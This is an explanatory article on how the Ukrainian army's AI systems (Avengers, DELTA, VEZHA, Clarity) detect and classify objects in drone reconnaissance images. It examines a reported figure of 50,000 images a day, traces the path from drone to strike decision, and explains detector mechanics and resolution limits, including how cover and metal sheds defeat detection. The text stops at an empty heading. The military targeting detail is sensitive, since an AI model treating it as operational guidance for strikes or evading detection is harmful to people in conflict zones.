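# AI classification of drone reconnaissance images by the Ukrainian army

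## The Kurier report and what the figure of 50,000 counts

The Ukrainian army uses artificial intelligence (AI) to sort the images its drones send from the front. Software searches photographs and video for vehicles, weapons and people, then marks and labels what it finds. An operator, who may be a soldier or an analyst, accepts, corrects or rejects the output. In May 2026 the Austrian daily Kurier reported that about 50,000 reconnaissance images pass through Ukrainian army servers each day, and that AI sorts what they show within seconds, for example distinguishing a tank from a transport vehicle or a combat unit from a rescue crew.

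Searches in German and English did not find the article, so its exact wording and Kurier's source for the number remain unchecked. The source might have been an officer with access to the servers, a software company or an older press release, which would not be equally reliable. Caution is also needed because Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had already published a figure of 50,000 in 2025, but for video streams per month.

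### What the drones film

A reconnaissance drone carries a camera over ground that soldiers cannot safely approach and sends the picture back by radio while it flies. Small quadcopters can hover over a single position. Fixed-wing drones, which fly like small aeroplanes, generally stay up longer and cover more ground. Much of the work is looking for what the other side has hidden. *From Collection to Decision*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes one such search. Ukrainian soldiers send a drone to a set of coordinates, and its thermal camera, which shows heat instead of light, reveals a combat vehicle under the trees. Analysts check the find against other intelligence and mark it on a shared map. A commander miles away reviews the target and sends an attack drone, which destroys the vehicle within minutes.

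The attack drone in that story depends on everything that came before it. Frank Sauer, who studies military technology at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, made the same point to Quint (2026) in *Warum Drohnen für einen Sieg der Ukraine nicht reichen*, a Kurier article on the limits of drone warfare. He said drones have a lasting effect only inside a larger system, and the first part he listed was working reconnaissance.

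A hidden vehicle may be visible for a few seconds of a flight that otherwise shows fields and empty roads, and somebody has to be watching the screen in those seconds. RNZ (2024) reported that one Ukrainian non-profit system, OCHI, was gathering video from more than 15,000 drone crews. In March 2026, Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* put the number of drones in the air at over 9,000. People also get tired, and in its September 2024 statement *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, the ministry claimed, among other benefits, that its software reduced errors from fatigue.

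### Detection, classification and identification

"Sorting" an image can mean detection, classification or identification, and any claim about what the software achieves depends on which is meant. If a drone photographs a vehicle half hidden under trees, detection means finding the vehicle in the image, typically by drawing a box round it. Classification means assigning it to a category, such as tank or truck. Identification means establishing its particular type, or which side or unit it belongs to.

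Each of these tasks requires more information than the one before. A blurred shape a few dozen pixels across may be enough for detection. The software needs to make out a feature such as a turret or tracks to tell a tank from a truck. To tell a Russian tank from a Ukrainian tank of the same model, someone needs to see markings or know who holds the ground there.

Kurier's first example, a tank and a transport vehicle, is plain classification. The second, a combat unit and a rescue crew, is much harder. Both consist of people and vehicles, and software could correctly label them all "person" and "truck" without settling which of the two groups it had found. Telling them apart requires identification, which means establishing whose people they are and what they are doing there. The target categories that *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists for its training data are tanks,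 artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. Rescue crews are not among them. The list may well be incomplete, but it fits Kurier's first example and gives no support to the second.

Official and press usage is looser than these definitions. In its statement of September 2024, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence wrote that the army's software automatically *detects* 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. A day later, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine uses AI tools to identify Russian equipment* (2024) gave the same claim as software that *identifies* "up to 12,000 enemy targets". The second version has a stronger verb and turns a flat number into a maximum. Figures like this change as people repeat them, even when nobody means to mislead, and the figure of 50,000 may have changed in the same way.

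### Streams by the month, images by the day

The ministry's figure of 50,000 comes from Yurii Myronenko, then deputy minister of defence, who spoke at the Defense Tech Valley summit in Lviv in autumn 2025. *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2025) quotes him as saying that fixed-wing drones along the front line generate "over 50,000 video streams each month". Myronenko did not define "stream", which here means a video feed. Presumably each flight produces one, though a feed that breaks off and resumes might count twice. He added that this video enables "precise identification" of enemy equipment and positions, again using "identification" loosely.

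The state-backed news site UNITED24 Media has since published two versions of its own. *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, of 1 October 2026, gives the ministry's number and month and links to its statement. But it replaces the fixed-wing drones with "unmanned systems", a term that would include every quadcopter at the front. *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, also from 2026, omits the month and says that VEZHA, the part of the army's battlefield management system that carries live video, now spots targets across "roughly 50,000 streams".

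The 50,000 in that last version is easier to read as a monthly total than as the number of feeds running at once. VEZHA carries video from fixed cameras as well as drones, but with 9,000 drones in the air, it would need some 40,000 cameras to reach 50,000 simultaneous feeds.

| When | Who | Number | What it counts | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence | 12,000 a week | pieces of enemy equipment detected | about 1,700 |
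| Autumn 2025 | Ukraine's Ministry of Defence | over 50,000 a month | video streams from fixed-wing drones | about 1,650 |
| May 2026 | Kurier | about 50,000 a day | reconnaissance images | 50,000 |
| 2026 | UNITED24 Media | roughly 50,000, no period | streams on which VEZHA spots targets | unknown |
| October 2026 | UNITED24 Media | over 50,000 a month | video streams from unmanned systems | about 1,650 |

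Once the reference to a month is dropped, "50,000 streams" could become "50,000 images a day" through two small errors, replacing "streams" with "images" and adding a new time period. Nothing shows that Kurier's figure arose this way. The possibility arises because the number and subject are the same, and a version without a time period was circulating in the year Kurier published its report.

Coincidence is a plausible alternative explanation, since round numbers near 50,000 are easy to arrive at in this field. For instance, the ministry's 12,000 detections a week come to about 52,000 a month, which has no evident connection with the number of streams. Kurier may also have had a new count from somebody who runs the servers. If so, the two figures would describe different things and could both be right.

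### What 50,000 images a day could be

Spread evenly over 24 hours, 50,000 images a day is about 35 a minute. At ten seconds per still image, reviewing a day's worth would take about 139 hours, which 18 people could cover in one eight-hour shift each. They would be slower than software and would miss things late in the shift. Still, if Kurier's figure covered all the material, the army could handle it by assigning a few dozen analysts.

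Drone cameras commonly record around 25 video frames, or single pictures, a second, so one camera produces 50,000 frames in about 33 minutes. Kurier's figure therefore cannot be a count of every frame that the drones film, or even a sizeable fraction of them. If only one in ten of those 9,000 airborne drones were on reconnaissance, 50,000 frames would come to about two seconds of video from each.

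The figure could still refer to streams, but counted per day. That would be 1.5 million a month, thirty times what Myronenko reported. His figure covered only fixed-wing drones, though, and quadcopters make many short flights. If each of the 15,000 crews in the OCHI system flew three or four times a day, they would produce about 50,000 recordings. If Kurier wrote *Aufnahmen*, which can mean photographs or pieces of film, this reading is more likely than the English translation "images" suggests.

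The figure of 50,000 most literally refers to still photographs. Drones do take them, and the data that Ukraine has opened to its allies contains pictures as well as video, according to Euromaidan Press. A drone that maps an area may take several hundred overlapping photographs in one flight, so one or two hundred such flights a day would produce 50,000. A count of photographs alone would leave out live video, which accounts for most of the AI's work according to the ministry's own statements.

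The published numbers fit together best if Kurier's 50,000 images are selected frames, meaning single pictures that software or an operator has picked out of the video. Dividing 50,000 by the 1,650 streams a day reported by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gives about 30 images per stream. The ministry already selects frames in this way when it prepares training material. It counts 5 million labelled frames in the collection it uses to train military AI, and UNITED24 Media wrote of "millions" of such frames from "tens of thousands" of combat flights. If both mean the same collection, each flight yielded roughly 50 to 500 frames, and the low end of that range is not far from 30.

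Thirty frames would be far too few for the search itself. In an hour-long stream they would be two minutes apart, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than three kilometres in that time, so it could pass a whole column of vehicles between two frames. If the figure counts selected frames, they are therefore more likely to be those in which the software marked something or which an operator saved than those the software searched. The ministry's older count of detections is consistent with this, since about 1,700 detected objects a day would yield 50,000 images if each object appeared in some 30 frames, which is little more than a second of video.

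Data volume offers a rough cross-check. Ritters (2026) reports in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* that more than five terabytes of footage a day flow into the archive that Ukraine has opened to its allies. Divided among 50,000 items, that is 100 megabytes each, far too much for an ordinary compressed photograph but about right for a short clip. Divided among 1,650 streams, it is three gigabytes each, roughly an hour or more of compressed high-definition video. The archive may not hold the same material that passes through the army's servers, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that streams of about an hour are a sensible assumption and that 50,000 still pictures would be a small part of what the drones record. If each stream lasts an hour, watching the fixed-wing streams alone would take more than 200 people a day, each watching one screen continuously for an eight-hour shift.

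### What would settle it

The Kurier article itself would help most, for the German noun and the name of whoever supplied the number. In Kurier's page data, the month comes first in at least one place. Quint's article of 5 August 2026 is dated 08.05.2026 there, which an Austrian reader would take for 8 May, so date searches and citations can easily go wrong.

Failing that, the ministry or the army could say whether the unit is a photograph, a frame, a clip or a stream, and whether 50,000 is an average or the total for one busy day. They could also say whether the count covers what enters the software or what comes out of it, and whether it includes material from quadcopters. None of these answers would obviously help the Russian army much, given how freely the ministry has published its other totals.

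The unit matters because readers can't interpret an error rate without knowing what is being counted. If, for illustration, the software attached one wrong label for every hundred items, operators would have 500 wrong labels to catch each day with 50,000 images, but 16 or 17 with 1,650 streams.

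## The path of an image from drone to strike decision

The servers in Kurier's report most likely run DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battlefield management system, which gathers reports and sensor data on a shared map. Drone video enters DELTA through VEZHA (Ukrainian for "tower"), the module for live video, where the Defence Ministry's AI platform, Avengers, searches it for enemy equipment. The ministry publishes totals for all three but says little about how they work. In December 2024, officials declined to give Reuters any information about Avengers, according to West Hawaii Today's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*.

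Two first-hand accounts from August 2026 fill part of the gap. In *Borrow What Works*, published by the Modern War Institute, James Andreasen describes the screens and the workflow. He is a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American assistance mission for Ukraine. He wants the US Army to license DELTA, so he has some reason to present it favorably. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) is a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front.

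### How DELTA reached the whole army

DELTA began as a digital map. In 2014 a volunteer group, Aerorozvidka, was testing reconnaissance drones to guide artillery in eastern Ukraine. Each sighting had to pass through a chain of radio calls, and by then the target had often gone. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder, told Méheut and Konovalova that the group created DELTA to solve this, with money from NATO. Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, dates DELTA's start to 2015, while *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates it to 2016.

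The army largely resisted DELTA for years and kept to paper maps. The software had 50 users on the eve of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, according to *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war* (Udinmwen, 2026). When Kyiv was nearly encircled, Honchar used it there to build a live picture of the Russian advance from incoming reports, some from civilians who had seen tanks drive past their houses. The Defence Ministry took over DELTA in 2023, and the software's developers began adding AI in 2024.

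On 6 August 2025 Defence Minister Denys Shmyhal announced a decree that introduced DELTA at all levels of the armed forces. He said it would become "the only source for all data exchange" (Rozouvan, *Ukraine's Delta system to become 'only source for data transfers' across AFU*). NATO Allied Command Transformation now says DELTA has more than 200,000 users.

This table shows, for each step of an image's path, what public sources document, what is inferred, and what is not public.

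| Step | Documented | Inferred or not public |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Drones and fixed cameras film the ground | Nothing of importance |
| Transmission | DELTA processes its data on cloud servers abroad | The route the video takes, and its delay |
| VEZHA | Users choose live feeds by unit and area | How a stream is counted |
| Avengers | Software searches the video for equipment | That it runs on servers; which streams it covers |
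| Marked detection | An alert or coloured frame appears on the screen | Whether Avengers draws the frames |
| Operator's check | A person reviews and classifies the object | How long this takes; what happens to rejected detections |
| Map entry | DELTA stores position, time, image and source | How the position is calculated |
| Choice of weapon | A local commander or strike crew acts on the entry | What the ministry's "prioritization algorithms" do |
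| Video check | Specialists verify the uploaded strike video | Their criteria, and how many videos they reject |

### From the camera to the operator's screen

A drone sends video by radio to its crew's control station, and from there the video has to reach VEZHA over the internet. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* describes DELTA's servers as being in foreign countries, out of reach of Russian strikes. Units with poor connections rely on the satellite service Starlink. If video takes the same route as the rest of the data, it leaves Ukraine and comes back before an operator a few kilometres from the filmed area sees the marked image.

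The 411th Separate Battalion "Yastruby" originally built VEZHA for its own needs. According to Ukrainska Pravda (2024), it was integrated into DELTA in October 2024. At the time, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine referred to footage from hundreds of drones in *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible*. By July 2026, the ministry reported more than 75,000 video streams a day in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*.

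Avengers seems to analyse only a small part of the video that DELTA carries. *What is the kill chain*, an explainer published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine in August 2026, gives a figure of more than 100,000 streams a month. That is about 3,300 a day, or roughly one in 22 of DELTA's streams. The ministry has not explained the gap. It may count streams differently in the two statements, or Avengers may cover only some of them, perhaps mainly those from fixed-wing reconnaissance drones, which produced over 50,000 streams a month in autumn 2025.

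The system carried 75,000 streams a day in July, so it could well have carried 50,000 a day in May. Kurier's 50,000 "images" are therefore more likely to be whole video streams than selected frames. If they are, AI did not sort all of them, unless Avengers covers far more than the ministry's monthly figure suggests.

Avengers continuously scans the footage it covers in the background, mainly for vehicles and military equipment. Andreasen describes an operator with thirty live feeds on the dashboard, chosen from a much larger pool. When Avengers detects a probable vehicle in one of them, an alert flashes beside the feed, even if the drone belongs to another crew. In October 2025 the ministry was still preparing night-time detection, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare*. By August 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* described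 a system that worked day and night.

At the command post of the First Separate Assault Regiment, Méheut and Konovalova saw coloured frames on the live video. Green meant Russian equipment, blue Ukrainian forces, and orange meant that friend and foe were hard to tell apart. A red frame marked a Russian soldier running along a line of trees. They do not name the program that drew the frames. Avengers is the most likely candidate, but Andreasen also reviewed footage from drone systems that put boxes and probable labels on the crew's display without using DELTA.

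It is unclear who or what decides which side an object belongs to. In Andreasen's account, the software flags a probable vehicle, and the operator then marks it as friendly, enemy or unknown. In the command post, however, the green and blue frames already marked objects by side. The software or a person may have assigned the side, or DELTA may have compared the object's position with the known positions of Ukrainian troops.

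### From the screen to the map

The operator watches the video and classifies the object only as specifically as the picture allows. Andreasen gives "car", "howitzer" and "personnel" as typical labels. The operator then publishes the object to a layer of the DELTA map, where everyone with access to that layer sees it immediately. In the case of the running soldier, a duty officer logged the coordinates in a computer, and a diamond-shaped marker appeared on the map for all units nearby. The coordinates presumably come from the drone's own position and the angle of its camera.

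Each marker has a record with the image or video, the time, the source and the name or handle of whoever reported the object. A strike crew that has doubts can message that person directly. Later sightings go into the same record, and analysts can correct the classification. One officer clicked on a Russian howitzer for the reporters and brought up the date of the first sighting, the number of attacks on it and the units that had carried them out.

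Colleagues can therefore trace a mistake to its origin and fix it. But an incorrect entry reaches them as quickly as a correct one, and it appears under a soldier's name rather than as a machine alert. They have to open the record to see how clear the original image was.

### From the map to a weapon

Once an object is on the map, the commander responsible for the area decides whether to attack it. In Andreasen's experience, Ukrainian forces delegate that authority to the lowest level able to act. While a reconnaissance crew keeps the object in view, a strike crew can already check whether it has the range, payload and time to attack. Three attack drones were in the air within minutes after the running soldier appeared on the map. The first missed, and the duty officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

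Software may also be used at this stage. The ministry's explainer mentions "prioritization algorithms" that help select the means of attack, but it does not name a program or describe which factors the algorithms consider. The ministry requires a human to make the final decision to engage.

### Strike videos and points

After a strike, troops upload their video to DELTA, where specialists from Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, verify the result. A confirmed hit means the drone struck its designated target, but Averre points out that the target may have survived. The ministry counted 105,798 confirmed hits in January 2026, 200,218 in June and 257,264 in October.

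Units have a strong reason to send in their footage, because confirmed hits earn them electronic points. They can exchange these for drones, electronic warfare systems and other equipment on a state marketplace, according to the Office of the President of Ukraine. The point values follow the Ministry of Defence's priorities. A Russian drone operator is worth twice as many points as an infantryman, according to UNN's *Ministry of Defense doubles "bonuses" for destroying enemy drone operators*. The ministry also planned to vary the points with the range of the strike, to encourage units to attack supply routes and drone crews further from the front, as it announced in *"Army of Drones Bonus" program delivers results*.

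Crews can also earn rewards for spotting targets. In October 2025 Shmyhal said that DELTA's automatic reporting now included targets detected more than 20 kilometres from the line of contact, with additional incentives for reconnaissance units. Public sources do not show whether a crew earns the same reward for a vehicle detected by Avengers as for one the crew spotted itself.

Points depend on the kind of target, so a unit gains if its target is labelled as a type worth more points. The check by outside specialists is a sensible safeguard against this, but it is much less useful for finding mistaken strikes. A unit earns no points for hitting the wrong vehicle, so it has little reason to submit the video. Deputy Defence Minister Yurii Myronenko acknowledged a related gap in February 2026, saying that the ministry could see every effective mission but not yet the ineffective ones, as quoted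 in Ukrinform's *Mission Control system records more than 2,800 strikes per day*.

That gap may have closed since. Mission Control, the DELTA module for managing drones, records all unmanned operations, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*. DELTA can therefore hold both the first, distant image of an object and the attack drone's close-up of it. The ministry could compare the two to work out how often the original label was right, but its published totals count only hits.

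### Clarity, the route through a laptop

Some images can reach an analyst without passing through VEZHA. Clarity, a program from a Ukrainian start-up, searches photographs and recorded video for Russian troops and equipment. It runs on an ordinary laptop without a central server, and an analyst can load the footage after the drone has landed. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, presented the program in September 2025, according to *Ukrainian "Clarity" AI tool detects Russian military equipment in photos and videos* (Hubina, 2025).

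More than 250 pilots, analysts and intelligence officers were using it by then, in units including Achilles, Nemesis, Rubizh and the 40th Coastal Defence Brigade. An advanced version, Clarity Pro, processes images and videos "in seconds" and places them on a map. It also generates and interprets orthophotoplans, which are photographic maps that software assembles from overlapping aerial pictures after correcting the distortion in each. The program therefore suits mapping flights better than the pursuit of a moving vehicle.

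How Clarity's finds get into DELTA is not documented, but an analyst probably enters them on the map like any other sighting. A count of what passes through army servers would miss photographs that stay on a laptop, so Kurier's figure, whatever its unit, may not cover everything that AI examines for the Ukrainian army.

### What the official figures measure

The ministry's count of 12,000 pieces of equipment a week dates from September 2024. Three months later, *Ukraine showcases battlefield technology at NATO Edge 24* (2024), published by NATO's communications agency, NCIA, gave the same weekly figure in its own text but quoted a Ukrainian officer who said 12,000 a day. The weekly figure is the ministry's own and the safer one to use. It is unknown whether a tank filmed by three drones is counted once or three times.

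However Avengers' detections are counted, AI supplied a small share of the objects on the map. CSIS reported that military personnel were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects to DELTA each month at about that time. Avengers made some 52,000 detections a month, which would have been less than a tenth of the entries even if operators had accepted them all. Trenches and infantry positions probably account for part of the difference, since the Avengers figure covers only vehicles and equipment.

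Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said at the London Defence Conference in 2025 that Avengers could detect a single piece of equipment in 2.2 seconds, as it reported in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*. Shmyhal repeated the number that October as an average. Neither statement specifies when the timing starts. If it starts when a vehicle enters the picture, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 60 metres before the detection appears. If it starts when the video reaches the server, the operator also has to wait for the transmission.

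A few seconds either way make little difference to how fast a strike follows. A battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that artillery used to need at least 20 minutes to open fire after a unit reported an enemy position, and now needs three to five. Detection is already over when the unit reports, so the time saved must come from the shared map and direct contact between units, which have replaced long radio exchanges. *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, similarly concludes that AI has mattered less in the war as a whole than connecting systems and data.

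Avengers helps at an earlier stage, by searching video that nobody has time to watch. The ministry's third figure is about this work. Its August 2026 explainer states that AI "can save analysts up to 90% of their time" in finding signs of the enemy in images and video. Censor.NET's *AI saves Defense Forces analysts up to 90% of their time* states instead that AI is "already saving" that much. InternetUA's *До 90% швидше* (2026) makes both claims in consecutive paragraphs. None of the three names the program that saves the time or describes any measurement of it.

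Eleven months earlier, Fedorov had credited Clarity with cutting analysts' workload by nearly 90%. By early 2026 he headed the defence ministry, which later issued the August figure. Both claims concern analysts who review photographs as well as video. That fits Clarity better than Avengers, which the ministry describes as a tool for video streams. Most likely, the ministry repeated his figure without naming Clarity. It may instead have measured several programs itself and found a similar reduction, but until it publishes such a measurement, the August statement does not independently confirm the claim for Clarity. The wording "up to 90%" would also be accurate if most analysts saved far less.

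### Software that steers the drone

Ukraine also uses AI to guide attack drones to their targets. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a drone pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Without the additional guidance, he said, "we simply could not hit it". Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists 46 AI products for drones on the state marketplace, including modules for target recognition and for guidance on the final approach.

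Guidance software may recognise vehicles much as Avengers does, but its output goes to the drone's controls. A person marks a target, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it through the last seconds of flight, when jamming often cuts the link to the pilot. An operator who gets a doubtful alert in VEZHA can look again, ask the crew or ignore it. But if the guidance software switches from a truck to the shed beside it, the drone flies into the shed, and the pilot may have no working link to correct it. Andreasen found that experienced pilots frequently prefer to fly the final approach by hand because they hit more often that way and notice when the software has locked onto the wrong object.

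Software on a server has ample computing power and can search video from many drones, but it is useless to a unit that has lost its connection. Onboard software is limited to a small computer and one camera, and is most valuable when the connection fails.

Where the software runs is a poor guide to what it does. A program on a reconnaissance drone that draws a box on the crew's display does the same job as Avengers, because a person then decides what to make of it. Some newer drones leave less to the person. In August 2026 the ministry said that models trained on Avengers' data also support drones that detect targets independently within a defined area. In June it had described drones that strike more than 50 kilometres behind the front, with a neural network that helps them identify and engage targets and recognise decoys, as Konyk (2026) reports in *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how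 AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*. If no operator confirms the target on such a flight, a wrong classification can lead straight to a strike.

According to Andreasen, systems that search for, select and attack targets on their own are still uncommon. An attack drone usually flies to a target that someone has entered on the DELTA map. If that entry is out of date or the identification was weak, the drone can fly to the wrong place even if its guidance works perfectly.

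## How the software detects and classifies objects

The Defence Ministry has not published the design of Avengers. The kind of neural network it uses, the categories it can assign and the score needed to alert an operator are not public. Maksym Korzhenevsky, who led the group that built the first version in 2022, spoke about its origins in dev.ua's *We did something we never dreamed of in 2022* but did not explain how it works. He recalled lawyers showing his colleagues a patent certificate with his name on it. A patent normally has to describe the invention, so part of the design may be on file, although states can keep military patents secret.

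The general method is well known because nearly all software that finds objects in pictures works roughly the same way. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* adds some detail on how the Avengers team prepared its data and tested its models.

### From labelled pictures to boxes on a screen

A detector is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Before training, its output is meaningless. To train it, people draw a box around every vehicle in a large set of pictures and label each box. The network predicts its own boxes and labels for each picture, and a formula measures how far these are from the human ones in position and category. The training program then changes each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over millions of pictures.

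The network learns to respond to turret shapes if doing so reduces its error during training, without anyone writing a rule that tanks have turrets. It may also come to rely on something accidental, such as churned mud, if the tanks in the training pictures usually stand in it.

Once trained, the network computes thousands of candidate boxes for each new picture. For every box it calculates a raw number for each category it knows, then converts these into confidence scores between 0 and 1. One common conversion is the softmax formula, in which *z* stands for the raw number:

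score of category *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ) ÷ (sum of e^(*z*) over all categories)

Suppose a box gets raw numbers of 2 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for artillery. The formula turns them into scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which add up to 1. The software discards boxes whose best score is below a threshold. It also removes duplicates by keeping only the higher-scoring box when two boxes with the same label overlap heavily. The operator sees the remaining boxes.

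A score of 0.67 can be read as a 67% chance that the object is a tank only if someone has collected many detections with scores near 0.67 and found that about 67% of them were right. Neural networks often give scores that are too high, and a score that was accurate on summer footage may not be accurate in snow. It is not clear whether VEZHA shows operators the score or only the frame around the object.

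A lower threshold raises recall, the share of the objects present that the software finds, but usually lowers precision, the share of its detections that are correct. For example, a vehicle under trees might score 0.35 while branches cover it and 0.55 when the drone passes a gap. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would alert the operator only at the gap. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would bring the alert earlier, but would also produce false alarms for any shed or hay bale that scores above 0.3. An operator with thirty feeds open, each producing one false alarm every ten minutes, would have to dismiss three a minute.

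Video helps the software rule out false alarms. A real vehicle stays in the picture from frame to frame, while a false alarm often flickers, so the software can wait until an object has appeared in several frames before raising an alert. CSIS mentions two kinds of network that developers commonly use for video: 3D convolutional networks, which look for patterns across several frames at once, and recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one frame to the next. It is unknown whether Avengers uses either of them.

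Live analysis takes a lot of computing because the software must process 30 or more frames a second, each with millions of pixels. Fast detectors commonly save time by shrinking each frame first, often to 640 pixels across. That is a third of the width of a high-definition frame, which is 1,920 pixels across, so a vehicle 12 pixels high shrinks to four. Cutting the frame into tiles and searching each at full resolution preserves the detail but takes at least six times as much computing.

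The Avengers and VEZHA teams have had to ration computing power too. According to CSIS, VEZHA ranks live videos by how much is happening in them, and flights over empty fields get low priority. For recorded video, the team runs the software only on the hardest footage, taken from high altitude or in low resolution. People review the clearer footage from low-flying Mavic quadcopters. This rationing may partly explain why Avengers seems to analyse only about one in 22 of DELTA's streams. It also means the software analyses a disproportionate amount of footage in which vehicles are tiny.

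For the same reason, Avengers probably consists of several detectors. CSIS reports that small models, each trained for a particular kind of footage, such as footage from one type of drone, were much more accurate than a single large model. An overall accuracy figure for Avengers would then be an average over models that may perform quite differently.

### A fixed list of categories

A detector can assign only the categories that its developers gave it. If those are tanks, trucks and artillery, and the detector uses the softmax formula, the three scores must add up to 1 whatever the object is. A tractor might therefore be labeled a truck with a score of 0.8. Many detectors avoid this by scoring each category separately or by adding a "background" category. The tractor's scores for all three categories can then be low, in which case the software shows nothing. Either way, the operator gets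 no indication that the image contains an object outside the detector's categories.

This makes the list of categories one of the most important facts about Avengers, but only part of it is public. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* lists tanks as targets but not trucks, although Kurier's example includes both a tank and a transport vehicle. The working list is almost certainly longer, because the version in Livingstone's (2026) *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* ends with "and more", and a detector that could not label trucks would be of little use against Russian supply lines.

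ZIR System, a Ukrainian firm that makes a guidance module for attack drones, has been more open. According to CSIS, its software distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. The civilian car category is useful even when an army isn't looking for civilian cars, because it gives the software a harmless label for them. Without that category, a civilian car may still score too low to be reported, or the software may label it as something military.

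Each new category needs its own training examples and creates new pairs that are easy to confuse, such as a minivan and a small truck. Developers can reduce this confusion by letting the software fall back on a broader label. If a box scores 0.45 for "tank" and 0.40 for "armoured vehicle", the software can report "some kind of armour" because the scores are too close to choose between them.

### Telling a tank from a transport vehicle

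A tank and an army truck look quite different in a clear view. The T-72, a common Russian tank, is about 2.2 metres high and 3.6 metres wide, with a turret, tracks and a gun that reaches well over two metres beyond the hull. An army truck is taller and narrower, with a cab, a windscreen, a cargo bed and wheels with gaps between them.

"Transport vehicle" can also mean an armoured carrier, which is harder to tell apart from a tank. The MT-LB, a Soviet design that Russia uses widely, carries troops and supplies inside a low armoured hull. It runs on tracks, as a tank does, so the software has to distinguish the two by the size of the turret and the presence of a long gun.

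As the distance to a vehicle increases, its small features disappear from the image first. If each pixel covers 20 centimetres, the turret of a T-72 is more than ten pixels across, but its road wheels are less than four and the gun barrel is about one pixel thick. At twice the distance with the same lens, each pixel covers 40 centimetres, so the barrel blends into the ground around it and the wheels become a dark strip that could equally be the shadow under a truck.

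The camera's angle affects which features of a vehicle are visible. From directly above, the turret and barrel stand out, but the hull hides most of the tracks. A low view from the side shows the tracks or wheels and the vehicle's height. From the front, the barrel points at the camera and appears as a dot. UNITED24 Media quotes Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, on the need for real examples of how a tank looks from different angles. A network trained mainly on side views cannot be relied on to recognise the same tank from above.

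Cover can hide all of a vehicle's identifying features at once. Branches and nets break up its outline, and since 2024 Russian crews have built metal sheds over some tanks to protect them from drones. The shed hides the turret and makes the tank look more like a barn. Anti-drone cages have also changed the shape of some trucks, so tanks and trucks now look more alike.

Thermal cameras find warm vehicles at night and under thin cover, but they record less detail. On small drones, they commonly produce images 640 pixels wide. If such a camera films the same width of ground as a high-definition camera whose pixels each cover 20 centimetres, each of its pixels covers 60 centimetres, and a tank is about four pixels high. An engine that has been off for hours gives off little heat for the camera to detect.

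### How many pixels are enough

The usual rule of thumb for how much detail an observer needs to detect or identify an object comes from a 1958 experiment by John Johnson, a scientist at a US Army laboratory. He had people look at scale models of military vehicles and a soldier through night-vision equipment, then found the finest pattern of dark and light bars they could make out under the same conditions. This let him express the detail needed for each task as a number of line pairs (one dark bar and one light bar) across the object's smallest dimension.

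On average, observers needed about 1 line pair to detect an object half the time, 4 to recognize it and 6.4 to identify it. Johnson used "recognition" to mean telling a tank from a truck, which is classification, and "identification" to mean naming the model of tank, which doesn't establish whose tank it is. A digital picture needs at least two pixels for each line pair, one dark and one light.

| Task | Line pairs | Pixels | Largest pixel that is enough for a vehicle 2.3 m high | Largest pixel that is enough for a person 0.5 m wide |
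|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 2 | 115 cm | 25 cm |
| Classification | 4 | 8 | 29 cm | 6 cm |
| Identification | 6.4 | about 13 | 18 cm | 4 cm |

With 20-centimetre pixels, a vehicle 2.3 metres high spans about 11 pixels, or nearly six line pairs. An observer could tell a tank from a truck more often than not, but would have trouble telling a Russian T-72 from a Ukrainian T-64. A person half a metre wide spans two or three pixels, enough to notice that something is there but far too few to see what the person is wearing or holding.

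A high-definition picture with 20-centimetre pixels covers a strip 384 metres wide. A drone with a wide lens (a 60-degree field of view) takes that picture from about 330 metres away. Zooming in to 10 degrees gives the same detail from about 2.2 kilometres, which lets reconnaissance drones stay at a distance. To classify a person at Johnson's level, a drone with the wide lens would have to come within roughly 100 metres.

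Johnson's figures are only a rough guide to what software can do. His observers looked for a few known targets against a plain background, whereas a detector has to search fields full of bushes, wrecks and craters. Compression and radio interference also blur drone video, so 11 recorded pixels may contain less detail than 11 sharp ones.

Software can also do better than the figures suggest because it can combine faint traces from many frames and searches the corners of the picture as thoroughly as the middle. CSIS found that the specialised models focus mainly on small objects in poor footage, where human eyesight and attention are weakest. But extra pixels help software only if the object resembles something in its training data. A person can recognise a tank under a metal shed in a sharp picture, while a detector trained without such examples may miss it at any resolution.

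### Where the training pictures come from

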